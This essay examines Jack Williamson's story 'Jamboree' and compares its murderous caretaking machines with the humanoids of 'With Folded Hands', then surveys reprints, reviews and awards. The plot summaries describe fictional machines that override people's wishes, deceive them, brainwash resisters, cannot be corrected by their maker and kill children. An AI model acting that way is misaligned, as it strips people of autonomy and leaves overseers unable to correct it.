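# Jack Williamson's "Jamboree" (1969) and the machine called Mother

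## The story and how its camp works

"Jamboree" is a short story by the American science fiction writer Jack Williamson, first published in 1969. After an apocalypse, two murderous machines, Old Pop and Mother, raise a group of children in a camp that borrows its customs from the scouts.

Williamson, born in 1908, spent much of his youth on an isolated farm and ranch in New Mexico. He had six years of schooling when he sold his first story, "The Metal Man", which the magazine *Amazing Stories* printed in 1928. In the 1950s he began to feel that a new generation of writers was leaving him behind (McCaffery, 1991, *An Interview with Jack Williamson*). He enrolled in graduate school at fifty to study English and received his doctorate from the University of Colorado in 1964, with a dissertation on H. G. Wells. By the end of 1969 he was 61 and teaching at Eastern New Mexico University in Portales,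 the small town where he lived for most of his adult life.

*Galaxy* magazine published "Jamboree" in its December 1969 issue. Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, December 1969* lists the issue as volume 29, number 4, a 164-page digest priced at 60 cents. Ejler Jakobsson edited it, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks.

Two reviews of *The Best of Jack Williamson*, a 1978 paperback that includes the story, describe some of what happens in it. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *The Best of Jack Williamson* page, Old Pop is a robot and Mother is a factory, and their job is to look after "a pack of youngsters" who belong to the Anthrax, Skull and Nuke Patrols. The reader writes that the children "only get so many jamborees" and hints at the rest with an ellipsis. Black Gate's *Unbearable Utopias and Harrowing Adventures on Alien Planets* compares the story to *Logan's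 Run* with children and finds some of its details quite disturbing. Neither review describes the children's daily routine, what the machines tell them about adults, how the machines watch them, or whether any of the children resist, and neither reveals the ending.

The story uses scouting terms. A patrol is a small group within a scout troop, and a jamboree is a large festive gathering of scouts. Real patrols are often named after animals, but Williamson's are named after a nuclear bomb, a death's head and a disease that armies have tried to turn into a weapon. The LibraryThing reader does not say what destroyed the old world or who named the patrols, but given the setting, the names may be relics of that catastrophe, handed down to children as mascots.

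Mother is the odder of the two machines. Judging by the LibraryThing reader's description, she is a factory that looks after children. The Black Gate reviewer refers loosely to "robotic beings" in a sentence that covers both "Jamboree" and an earlier Williamson story. The LibraryThing description deserves more weight because it distinguishes between the two machines and is the only one of Mother by herself. Neither reviewer calls her a computer, though a factory that can look after children presumably contains something like one. Neither mentions what the factory makes, if it still makes anything.

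The evidence suggests that children are killed for growing up. *Logan's Run*, a 1967 novel by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson, describes a society that puts its people to death at 21; the 1976 film raises the age to 30 and makes the deaths a public ceremony before a cheering crowd. A reviewer who compares the story to *Logan's Run* very probably has an age limit in mind, and perhaps the ceremony as well. The LibraryThing reader's remark about the number of jamborees may describe the same rule, because if jamborees come at regular intervals, a limit on how many a child gets is also an age limit.

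The remark would also fit a lottery in which every jamboree takes some of the children and each child is eventually taken, but the comparison with *Logan's Run* makes that less likely. Neither review mentions misbehaviour, and a limit that applies to "the kiddies" in general does not sound like a punishment. The machines may also kill disobedient children, since a camp could have both rules.

Neither reviewer reports any reason the machines give for the killing, or says who built them. The LibraryThing reader describes Old Pop and Mother as "charged with" the children's care, which implies that somebody gave them a task that at least included looking after children. According to the Black Gate reviewer's summary of the afterword to the 1978 collection, Williamson thought technology was neutral and did good or evil according to human intentions. On that view, the machines' makers would be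 the source of the killing in "Jamboree", though they may not have wanted it.

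## "Jamboree" compared with Williamson's humanoid stories

Williamson had been writing about well-meaning robots long before "Jamboree". His best-known story about them, "With Folded Hands", appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and two novels followed it. The robots in these stories, which he called humanoids, go to great lengths to keep people alive, so they are useful to compare with Mother.

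### "With Folded Hands"

Underhill sells household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. They are huge and clumsy, and he has to repeat an order slowly before one of them will stop clearing away an uneaten dinner. One afternoon he finds a new shop offering humanoids, black robots smaller than a man, which run the shop without human staff. The sign in the window gives their governing rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." One great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls all the humanoids, so once one of them has read Underhill's name off his business cards, they all know him.

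The takeover begins as a sales campaign, with the humanoids offering every household a free trial. The next morning one of them visits Underhill's office and asks him to sign his property over to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its services. It calls this a legal formality and invites him to consult a lawyer, but also tells him he has no real choice. During the day one of his salesmen quits because the salesman's new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer wants a refund for an android. The bank, impressed by the sum the humanoids have deposited there, refuses Underhill another loan.

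Driving home in a rage, he runs a stop light and is caught by a police officer who is a humanoid. It does not fine him, since its function is "not to punish men". It tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that nobody will need a police force once the humanoids supervise everyone completely. That evening, little more than a day after he first saw the shop, a humanoid opens his kitchen door to him. Later in the story, the humanoids forbid anything that might endanger a person, scrutinise everything people do and prevent them from killing themselves.

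The directive requires the humanoids to obey people as well as guard them, but guarding takes priority when the two conflict. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, the humanoid replies that the directive makes this impossible. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* points out that Isaac Asimov had set out his Three Laws of Robotics five years earlier. Those laws forbid a robot to harm a person or let one come to harm, and they require it to obey any order that does not conflict with that duty. In the society's view, Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle rather than returning to the hostile robots of older fiction. He hardly needed to change the rules, since protection already outranks obedience in Asimov's laws and the humanoids only have to interpret harm very broadly.

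The humanoids count unhappiness as harm. Their directive does not mention happiness, but they say they exist to increase it and boast of having eliminated unhappiness on many other planets. By their reasoning, anyone who stays miserable in their care must have something wrong with him. They operate on the brains of people who resist, and the patients live contentedly afterwards.

Underhill's lodger, a sick old scientist named Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. On Wing IV he had discovered rhodomagnetics, an imaginary force that is related to rhodium and its neighbouring metals as magnetism is to iron. The discovery led to a war that devastated the planet. In his grief he designed machines to look after humanity and made sure that no human could turn them to bad ends. That precaution also prevented anyone from correcting them, and Sledge has been running from them for nearly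 fifty years.

Sledge and Underhill try to stop the humanoids by aiming a rhodomagnetic beam at Wing IV. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, the device is meant to turn off the Prime Directive. It fails, and the humanoids take Sledge away for surgery. He comes back happy, with no memory of his former life. According to the Writing Atlas summary, his past is now explained away as the result of a brain tumour.

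A humanoid then notices Underhill shuddering and asks whether he is unwell. Galaxy Press quotes his desperate answer: "I've just found out that I'm perfectly happy". He has seen what the humanoids do to unhappy people. In the last paragraph, which Black Gate reprints, a car takes him back to his splendid home, and he folds his hands on his knees because he has nothing left to do.

### *The Humanoids* and *The Humanoid Touch*

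The first novel, *The Humanoids*, ran in *Astounding* from March to May 1948 as "... And Searching Mind" and came out as a book in 1949. About ninety years after the events of "With Folded Hands", the humanoids reach the planet of Clay Forester, a government physicist working on a secret weapon. They stop his research and ban tobacco, alcohol, unsupervised sex and human drivers. When his wife complains of boredom, they give her a drug called euphoride, which wipes her mind and leaves her happy. Forester joins a band of rebels with psychic powers such as teleportation and sets out to change the Prime Directive at its source, but he fails. The humanoids alter his mind, and he wakes thirty years later with no wish to resist them.

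The idea for the psychic powers came from John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*. Campbell had contributed nothing to "With Folded Hands", which he accepted as it stood, but he then suggested that Williamson look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was studying psychic phenomena at Duke University. Williamson told McCaffery that he read a couple of Rhine's books and half believed them for a few days. He had planned a bleaker ending, in which the humanoids learn the psychic powers themselves and use them to brainwash everybody. Readers would have seen this from the viewpoint of people who had been brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

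Williamson considered the published ending "ambiguous and unsatisfactory". He recalled reviews in some fifty newspapers, no two of which understood it the same way. McCaffery, too, asked him about the robots' defeat by psychic powers, although the psychic rebels lose. In outline, the published ending is not so far from the planned one, since Forester also ends up contented after the humanoids have worked on his mind. But before that happens, the humanoids' inventor (Mansfield in the novel) kindly explains their purposes to him, and readers have to decide whether to believe the explanation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Williamson, Jack* finds a suggestion in the novel that the humanoids are contriving to make people transcend the human condition, which would mean that they have educated Forester as well as brainwashed him.

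In *The Humanoid Touch* (1980), Williamson tried to work out an alternative. The sequel is set in the distant future at the far end of the galaxy, where the humanoids make euphoria compulsory. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the sequel lost the earlier novel's ambiguity, but Williamson had thought of that ambiguity as a fault to repair. He never had such doubts about "With Folded Hands". He told McCaffery that it was his favourite of his stories and had come out exactly as he wanted.

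Some readers have compared the humanoids to real machines. In his introduction to *The Best of Jack Williamson* (1978), Frederik Pohl recounts a meeting between Williamson and Marvin Minsky, who founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Minsky considered *The Humanoids* the best nontechnical description so far of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate. In 2024 the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg suggested in *Asimov's Science Fiction* that Elon Musk's Optimus robot was the humanoids made real, including their worst drawbacks. Both comparisons concern the humanoids, not Mother.

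### The atomic bomb and the crib

McCaffery connected "Jamboree" with these stories when he told Williamson that his fiction, from "With Folded Hands" through the *Starchild* novels of the 1960s and up to "Jamboree", had often dealt with people "destroyed by supposedly benevolent machines or governments". The *Starchild* novels, which Williamson wrote with Pohl, set an oppressive central society against the freedom of a frontier in space. McCaffery then asked where this fear had come from when Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands", and Williamson's reply is about that story.

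Williamson said he wrote it just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb was beginning to haunt people. It grew out of a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously in the long run. The specific idea came from an unfinished story about an astronaut and a robot companion. Gravity, extreme temperatures and radiation did not hurt the robot, and looking at the fragment made Williamson feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. The theme, he wrote in his notes, was that the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive.

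McCaffery suggested that the story was also partly about a child rebelling against a protective mother. Williamson agreed, but said he had recognised this only much later. He had spent his first three years on a ranch high in the Sierra Madre in Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of a door. The place terrified his mother, who feared that he would be stung by a scorpion, attacked by a mountain lion or a bear, or kidnapped. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it long after he needed to be out crawling on the floor. He called the crib "a psychological prison" and said it had left him with a deep distrust of benevolent protection. It was a trap because he loved the people who were overprotecting him and so could not hate them.

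Williamson's crib fits the humanoids much better than it fits the machine in "Jamboree". The machine's name, Mother, invites the comparison, and McCaffery had mentioned the story a moment earlier, but Williamson did not make the connection himself. The ranch house had a mud floor with scorpions on it, so his mother was right about the danger, but she was wrong about how much protection a small boy could bear. The same could be said of the humanoids, whose inventor had seen a war devastate his planet, whereas in "Jamboree" the danger to the children comes from the machines that look after them.

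Another passage in the interview may be closer to the camp. Williamson said that people are born "naked, screaming animals" and need society to civilise them, so he did not object to training children as such, but he worried about how far it could go. He gave the example of China, which he said teaches children early on to sacrifice everything for the state or the party, and he regretfully expected the future to look like this. He was speaking about fifteen years after "Jamboree" and did not mention the story. But its camp, which organises children into patrols and then kills some of them, resembles what he feared at least as much as it resembles a crib.

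### Two kinds of machine

The LibraryThing reader, who covers both stories in a single review, describes "With Folded Hands" as being about technology "smothering humanity with its care" and "Jamboree" as a blackly funny look at "some murderous technology". Black Gate groups the two together as warnings about technology, but that broader description fits a machine that kills as well as one that smothers people with care. The case for reading "Jamboree" as another story of smothering care therefore has to rest on the story's details, and most of them count against it.

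Adults suffer most from the humanoids, which look after everybody and treat grown men and women like toddlers. Underhill has a trade, a family and some skill with his hands (on the first evening he mends a screen door, whistling), and the humanoids leave him no use for any of it. Mother and Old Pop look after actual children, who need supervision, so it is not insulting in itself. If the children die when they reach a certain age, as the comparison with *Logan's Run* suggests, then both stories lead to a world without adults, but the humanoids bring it about by making adults helpless and Mother by not letting children live long enough to grow up.

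The humanoids count injury, risk, and eventually boredom and grief as harm, but neither reviewer of "Jamboree" reports what Mother counts as harm. An age limit would make sense if her makers had feared adults, as survivors of an apocalypse might well do. The humanoids' own rules leave a small opening for such reasoning, because a humanoid may injure one person to prevent a greater injury to another. A machine that expected every adult to start wars could stretch that exception to cover killing adults. This is speculation about Mother, however, and the humanoids themselves would not need to kill anyone for such a reason, since they can make a dangerous person harmless with surgery or euphoride.

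The clearest difference is that the machines in "Jamboree" kill children in their care, while the humanoids prevent even suicide. Part of the horror of Underhill's position is that it will last as long as the humanoids can keep him alive. A reader who objects to the humanoids has to argue that safety and contentment are not enough for a good life, and some people would disagree. Objecting to the machines in "Jamboree" doesn't require that argument, because they fail the most ordinary standard of child care.

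The humanoids are patient with dissent at first. They answer Underhill's shouting politely and let him keep his business until it collapses. They later operate on people who keep resisting, though someone who pretends to be happy may escape surgery, as Underhill apparently does. How Mother and Old Pop treat a rebellious child is unknown. If there is an age limit, however, obedience would not save any child, because obedient children grow up as fast as the others. Obeying Mother would therefore help a child less than submitting to the humanoids helps Underhill.

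Underhill also remembers Two Rivers before the humanoids came, and he has to sit in the car knowing what he has lost. Sledge has lost his memory and feels fine. The children in the camp have grown up among machines after the old world ended, so they probably have no free life to remember. If so, the reader knows what is missing but the children don't, and Williamson may make the reader feel this through the contrast between the cheerful language of scouting and what happens at the jamboree. That would fit the black humour the LibraryThing reader found in the story.

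The machines' sincerity is harder to compare. Schlock Value's *"With Folded Hands" by Jack Williamson* (2021) attributes the story's genius to its robots being extremely helpful rather than evil invaders. Their concern does seem to be real, but they still deceive people. They present a takeover as a free trial, and in *The Humanoids* one of them passes for years as the human aide of a planet's president. In "Jamboree", somebody apparently told Mother to look after the children. She may be following her instructions faithfully, she may be pretending to care, or something in the factory may have gone wrong since the apocalypse. McCaffery's phrase "supposedly benevolent" covers all of these possibilities. It suits "Jamboree" rather better than "With Folded Hands", where the problem is that the benevolence is genuine.

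"Jamboree" and "With Folded Hands" have less in common than the theme of smothering care suggests. In both, machines in charge of people do them terrible harm. The harm in "With Folded Hands" comes from too much protection, but the children in "Jamboree" needed more protection than they got.

### The series question

One bibliography, Author Wars, goes further and makes "Jamboree" part of the same series, but only on the older of its two pages about the story. That page files it under "Series: Humanoids". The newer page has no series label, although the site still uses the label on another newer page, *With Folded Hands*.

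Other lists leave out "Jamboree". Telltale Books' page for *With Folded Hands* is meant to list every story in the Humanoids series, and it names "With Folded Hands", "And Searching Mind", *The Humanoids*, *The Humanoid Touch* and "The Humanoid Universe". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also omits "Jamboree". Its checklist mainly covers books, which might explain why a short story is missing, but its account of the series discusses "With Folded Hands" without mentioning "Jamboree".

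Nothing that reviewers report from "Jamboree" supports the label. The humanoids are identical, carry serial numbers, and call themselves "we" because a single brain runs them all. Old Pop has his own name, and Mother is a factory. The LibraryThing and Black Gate reviewers read both stories in the same book, and neither equates their machines. The Prime Directive is even stronger evidence against the label. A humanoid that killed the children in its care would break the one rule that defines it, unless Williamson had supplied some remarkable excuse, which a reviewer would probably have mentioned. The older page's label is most likely a mistake, or reflects somebody's feeling that the stories belong together.

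### Williamson's view of technology

Neither story shows that Williamson opposed machines. But "With Folded Hands" fits poorly with the view in his 1978 afterword that everything depends on human intentions. Sledge's intentions were excellent, and the atomic-age worry Williamson described to McCaffery was that good intentions might not be enough. One can reconcile the two statements by saying that the humanoids have no malice of their own and do only what Sledge's rule requires. But then a great deal depends on how well the maker foresees the consequences, which the word "intentions" doesn't cover.

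Williamson was more hopeful in the interview than in either story. He thought people had lost too much of their old faith in technology, and he called any utopia without it "wrongheaded". He said that people burned the prairies and forests after learning to make fire and devastated the land after learning to plough, but that each advance allowed more people to live, with better institutions and more comforts.

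Williamson seems to have needed this hope while writing "With Folded Hands". According to the LibraryThing reader, he started the story, then turned to "The Equalizer", an optimistic tale in which technology benefits the individual, to recover his balance. He accepted only afterwards that the humanoids' logic allowed no escape, and then finished the darker story. *Astounding* printed "The Equalizer" in March 1947 and "With Folded Hands" four months later.

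Williamson told McCaffery that the New Wave, the movement that brought literary experiment and darker themes into science fiction in the 1960s, came from a misguided terror of technology and an ignorance of science. He accused it of forecasting nightmares such as "mechanized oppression", a phrase that fairly describes his own "Jamboree", published in 1969.

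## How the story was plotted, reprinted, reviewed and treated by the awards

Williamson used "Jamboree" to teach plotting in *Those Who Can* (1973), a textbook on writing science fiction that reprinted the story with his essay "Plotting 'Jamboree'". The editor, Robin Scott Wilson, was a former CIA employee turned writer and teacher who had helped found the Clarion workshop, a six-week course for new science fiction writers, in 1968. According to Small House of Everything's *Forgotten Book* (2021), Wilson asked each contributor for one of their own stories and a short essay about it. He arranged the results under plot, character, setting, theme, point of view and style. "Jamboree" opens the book as the first example of plot.

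Williamson apparently picked the story himself. He liked "With Folded Hands" better, but it is much longer, and Wilson's contributors mostly sent recent work (eleven of the thirteen stories date from 1966 or later). Williamson had written very little science fiction in graduate school, so if Wilson wanted something recent, he had few stories to choose from. Still, he probably wouldn't have offered a story as a model of plotting if he thought its plot was weak.

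### Theme first, then plot

When McCaffery asked Williamson whether he still began a story with an abstract idea and filled in the plot and characters later, Williamson said he worked that way more than ever. He first needed a historical or philosophical concept whose implications he could work out. Then he built a narrative from whatever appealed to his imagination, looking for a plot that would entangle people in the theme. He didn't want the theme to be the heart of the story, because he thought readers respond to the tension between characters.

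Williamson would stop after a few pages, or a few chapters of a novel, to make sure that the theme was coming across. He had to know the ending and the main conflicts while he worked, but he let a story change in ways he hadn't planned. Some of his best ideas came when he woke at night to plan episodes. He did not believe he had ever started with the characters. The closest he had come was with Giles Habibula of his *Legion of Space* series, whom he based on Shakespeare's Falstaff.

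Williamson was describing his general habits some fifteen years after "Jamboree", but he said they had not changed, so the story probably began with a theme too. If the theme was machines that betray the children in their care, a scout camp would have suited it, because it has groups of children, leaders they are supposed to trust, and a big event for the plot to build towards. But the scouts may have come first. "With Folded Hands" grew partly out of an abandoned story about an astronaut and his robot, so Williamson may not always have worked in the order he described.

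Williamson defended plot most fully in Dave Truesdale's *Classic Jack Williamson Interview* (1976). He said many experimental writers regarded plotting as crude and primitive. He thought a writer could use plot to reveal character, state a theme and animate a setting, and that this approach worked best for most writers and most readers. He had learned this from the pulp magazines. Stories for *Astounding* had to have a beginning, a middle and an end, with motivated characters who reveal themselves through action.

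By 1976 Williamson also taught linguistics, and he drew on it for another argument: a story should have a problem and a solution, much as a sentence needs a subject and a predicate. He felt that a story without this pattern lost one possible source of meaning. The analogy is rather loose. Nobody solves Underhill's problem in "With Folded Hands", and readers still find meaning in it easily. Williamson could answer that a final defeat completes the pattern as well as a victory does, but then "solution" means little more than "ending".

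### Style and the New Wave

The LibraryThing reader who found "Jamboree" blackly funny also called it "stylistically inventive", without giving examples. The praise stands out because the reader reviewed fourteen stories and said little about the style of most of them, though they called "The Cold Green Eye" "stylistically effective if predictable". Some of the black humour presumably comes from the names, since Old Pop sounds like a kindly scoutmaster and Nuke Patrol like a child's idea of fun. The reader's phrase "a pack of youngsters" may be part of the joke too, because a pack is also a group of Cub Scouts.

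In *Authorgraphs* (1969), an interview in the April issue of the science fiction magazine *If*, Williamson said that his early stories now seemed too flowery to him. He had written them under the influence of A. Merritt, a popular fantasist of the 1920s with a lush, poetic style. Now he was trying for "something leaner and simpler", and he liked the way Hemingway wrote. Williamson taught English for most of the year and wrote science fiction in the summers, so he probably wrote "Jamboree", which came out eight months after the interview, during one of those summers.

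In the same interview he said he was generally a little cool towards the New Wave. As he understood it, the movement threw out the tested ideas of plot and characterisation in favour of radical experiments in language and presentation. But he did not mind experiment as long as the story still worked. He thought J. G. Ballard's "The Drowned Giant" was a classic, and he very much liked Samuel R. Delany's novel *The Einstein Intersection*, which he found dazzling in style, with believable characters and interesting action.

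James McGlothlin, who reviewed *The Best of Jack Williamson* for Black Gate, connects Williamson with the New Wave more closely than Williamson might have liked. He writes that the stories, which are in roughly chronological order, progress from juvenile pulp through a "New Wave"-ish era, which he associates with Harlan Ellison, to darker and more mature work. He doesn't name a story from that era, but "Jamboree" (1969) is the best candidate by date. It is the only story in the book from the 1960s, and the ones before and after it date from 1954 and 1976.

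This was easy to reconcile in 1969 with Williamson's complaint about nightmares of "mechanized oppression." He noticed then that the New Wave writers were rather pessimistic, but he objected mainly to their neglect of plot, so a grim story with an inventive style and a strong plot was consistent with his views. Seven years later he told Truesdale that many of the movement's experiments had already been tried in mainstream fiction, without much success, but that its concern for style and craftsmanship had improved the whole field.

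Williamson was harshest about the movement when talking to McCaffery in the mid-1980s, by which time he complained mostly about its gloom. He said it had dwelt on war, racism, crime and pollution, and had hidden its "glib pessimism" behind devices borrowed from Joyce and Faulkner. He granted that it had made writers more aware of language, but he thought it had failed to move people. "Jamboree" could be called pessimistic too, though a defender could say that one dark story by a generally hopeful man is not glib. The contradiction is mostly between the story and Williamson's later views.

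### Reprints

*Galaxy* was losing readers when it printed "Jamboree". The December 1969 issue reported an average circulation of 51,479 over the year, nearly a third less than the 75,300 that Author Wars' *Galaxy Magazine, January 1969* gives for the January issue. The December cover illustrated T. J. Bass's "Half Past Human". The British edition carried "Jamboree" in January 1970, and the British *Science Fiction Monthly*, a 28-page tabloid, reprinted it in December 1974.

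Since then the story has appeared in eleven books, according to Author Wars. Five are collections of Williamson's own work. The first was *People Machines*, a 75-cent Ace paperback of 1971, and *The Best of Jack Williamson* followed in 1978. *Into the Eighth Decade* has only 118 pages, so there was limited room for stories. The two Haffner Press volumes, *Seventy-Five* and *At the Human Limit*, are weaker evidence of the story's standing. *At the Human Limit* belongs to an eight-volume set of his collected stories, which would have included "Jamboree" regardless of what anyone thought of it. Both volumes also reprint the essay on plotting, as Author Wars' *Plotting "Jamboree"* shows.

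The other six books are anthologies, and their editors had more freedom to leave the story out. Roger Elwood and Vic Ghidalia included it in *Young Demons* in 1972. The title is an odd fit because, going by the reviews, the children in "Jamboree" are the victims, and any demons would be the machines. The story also appeared in the horror anthology *Masters of Darkness III*. McGlothlin found little in *The Best of Jack Williamson* that he considered horror, so he would probably disagree with the anthology's editor about whether "Jamboree" qualifies.

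Melinda Snodgrass reprinted "Jamboree" in *A Very Large Array* (1987), her anthology of fantasy and science fiction from New Mexico, published by the University of New Mexico Press. Living in New Mexico must have helped Williamson get in, but it would not explain why she chose this story over the dozens of others he had published.

Teachers may have done the most to keep the story in circulation. SFADB, a database of science fiction awards and anthologies, places *Those Who Can* among the earliest in a run of science fiction textbooks that began in 1970 with Robert Silverberg's *The Mirror of Infinity*. In Silverberg's book, a critic introduces each story, and Williamson was one of the critics. In *Those Who Can*, Wilson had the writers discuss their own stories. Many of the later textbooks used science fiction to teach other subjects, such as psychology, sociology and American government.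 A student reading "Jamboree" in Wilson's book would have focused first on how Williamson put the story together and second on its warning about machines.

St. Martin's reissued the book in 1996. Author Wars' *Those Who Can* quotes the back cover, on which the editor David Hartwell says he had taught with the book's help "for two decades". In the same year, Hartwell and Milton Wolf included "Jamboree" in *Visions of Wonder*, a 798-page anthology they edited for the Science Fiction Research Association, the scholarly society for the field. Hartwell had presumably known the story for years from teaching with the earlier book, which may be partly why it was included.

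Frederik Pohl reprinted "Jamboree" in *The SFWA Grand Masters, Volume One*, which collects work by the first writers to receive the Grand Master award of the Science Fiction Writers of America. As the second recipient, Williamson was bound to be included, but Pohl chose which stories would represent a career that had begun in 1928. Pohl, an old friend and collaborator of Williamson's, knew his work well but was not a neutral judge of it.

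### Reviews

The earliest description of the story cited here is the publisher's blurb for *The Best of Jack Williamson*, which advertises "Jamboree" and four of the book's other thirteen stories. Its heading for all five, "The Starsweeping Sagas of Jack Williamson", doesn't suit a story about a scout camp very well. John O'Neill's *Vintage Treasures* at Black Gate reprints the lines, which present the jamboree as the year's best event for anyone who returned from it. The blurb gives away a good part of the surprise. It also indicates that some of the children survive each jamboree and that the event is annual, which supports the idea that a limit on jamborees is an age limit.

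Both reviewers who discuss the story wrote after Williamson's death in 2006, so their reviews are not evidence of how readers reacted in 1969. McGlothlin's comparison with *Logan's Run* may draw on the film as much as the novel. A reader of *Galaxy* in 1969 could have known only the novel, and might have compared the story to summer camp instead.

McGlothlin gives "Jamboree" two sentences in a long review. He had never heard of Williamson before reading the book, but he enjoyed its variety and recommended it to fans of classic science fiction. In what appears to be his reply to a comment below the review, however, he says that Williamson would not make his top ten in the publisher's *Best of* series. His remark about disturbing details is therefore not an admirer's attempt to promote the story.

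The LibraryThing reader is more enthusiastic about Williamson and more specific about "Jamboree". Three other readers on the same page disliked the collection. One thought it pulpy, sexist and awkward, another also objected to the sexism, and the third would "count none of the works as being literary". This last remark contradicts the claim that "Jamboree" is stylistically inventive, but it is less specific than the praise, which was about this story. It covers fourteen stories, most of them from the pulps, and the accompanying complaint about purple prose concerns the early ones.

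Reviewers of *Those Who Can* tend to discuss pieces other than "Jamboree". The reviewer at Small House of Everything found all thirteen stories thoroughly entertaining and thought the most effective essay was probably Damon Knight's, written as notes on his own story "Masks". A reader on LibraryThing's *Robin Scott Wilson* page considered the stories variable, praised Delany's essay, and complained that Wilson had included a story of his own, which the reader called "easily the worst".

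### Awards

"Jamboree" was not nominated for either of the main science fiction awards. It was not on the writers' association's Nebula ballots for 1969 or 1970. Delany won the 1970 Hugo for best short story, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose. The other finalists were Gregory Benford, Ursula K. Le Guin, Larry Niven and Robert Silverberg. *Galaxy* had its own $1,000 award, and an advertisement in *If* named Clifford D. Simak as the winner for 1968. Author Wars lists no awards or nominations for "Jamboree".

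The textbook did a little better than the story. Author Wars lists *Those Who Can* as a nominee for best reprint anthology or collection in the Locus Poll, a vote by readers of the magazine *Locus*. Some of the other stories in the book had already done well with voters, including Kate Wilhelm's "The Planners", which had won a Nebula.

"Jamboree" was not nominated, but Williamson did not think the awards system was very reliable. He told Truesdale that the Nebula voters had no agreed criteria, that most of them did not read all the eligible stories, and that some politicking went on. He doubted that the fans who voted for the Hugos were any more honest, though there were more of them. He still thought the awards generally went to good work and brought it wider attention. Voters could easily have missed a short story in a magazine with a shrinking readership, but the same was true of any other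 story in *Galaxy* that year. They may also have read "Jamboree" and preferred something else.

"With Folded Hands" has received honours that "Jamboree" has not. It finished in the top ten on a ballot of seventy-six when the Science Fiction Writers of America voted on older stories for an anthology of the field's best longer fiction. "Jamboree" was too recent to be eligible for that vote. In 2018 the Libertarian Futurist Society inducted "With Folded Hands" into its Prometheus Hall of Fame.

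Williamson's other honours were for his career or for other works. The Science Fiction Research Association gave him its Pilgrim Award for criticism in 1973, and he became a Grand Master in 1976. His autobiography, *Wonder's Child*, won a Hugo in 1985. He received the World Fantasy Award for lifetime achievement in 1994 and the Horror Writers Association's lifetime award in 1998. McGlothlin attributes the horror honours to Williamson's darker themes and endings, and "Jamboree" and several other stories may have contributed to that reputation. He eventually won both a Hugo and a Nebula for fiction with "The Ultimate Earth", a novella that *Analog* published in 2000, when he was 92.
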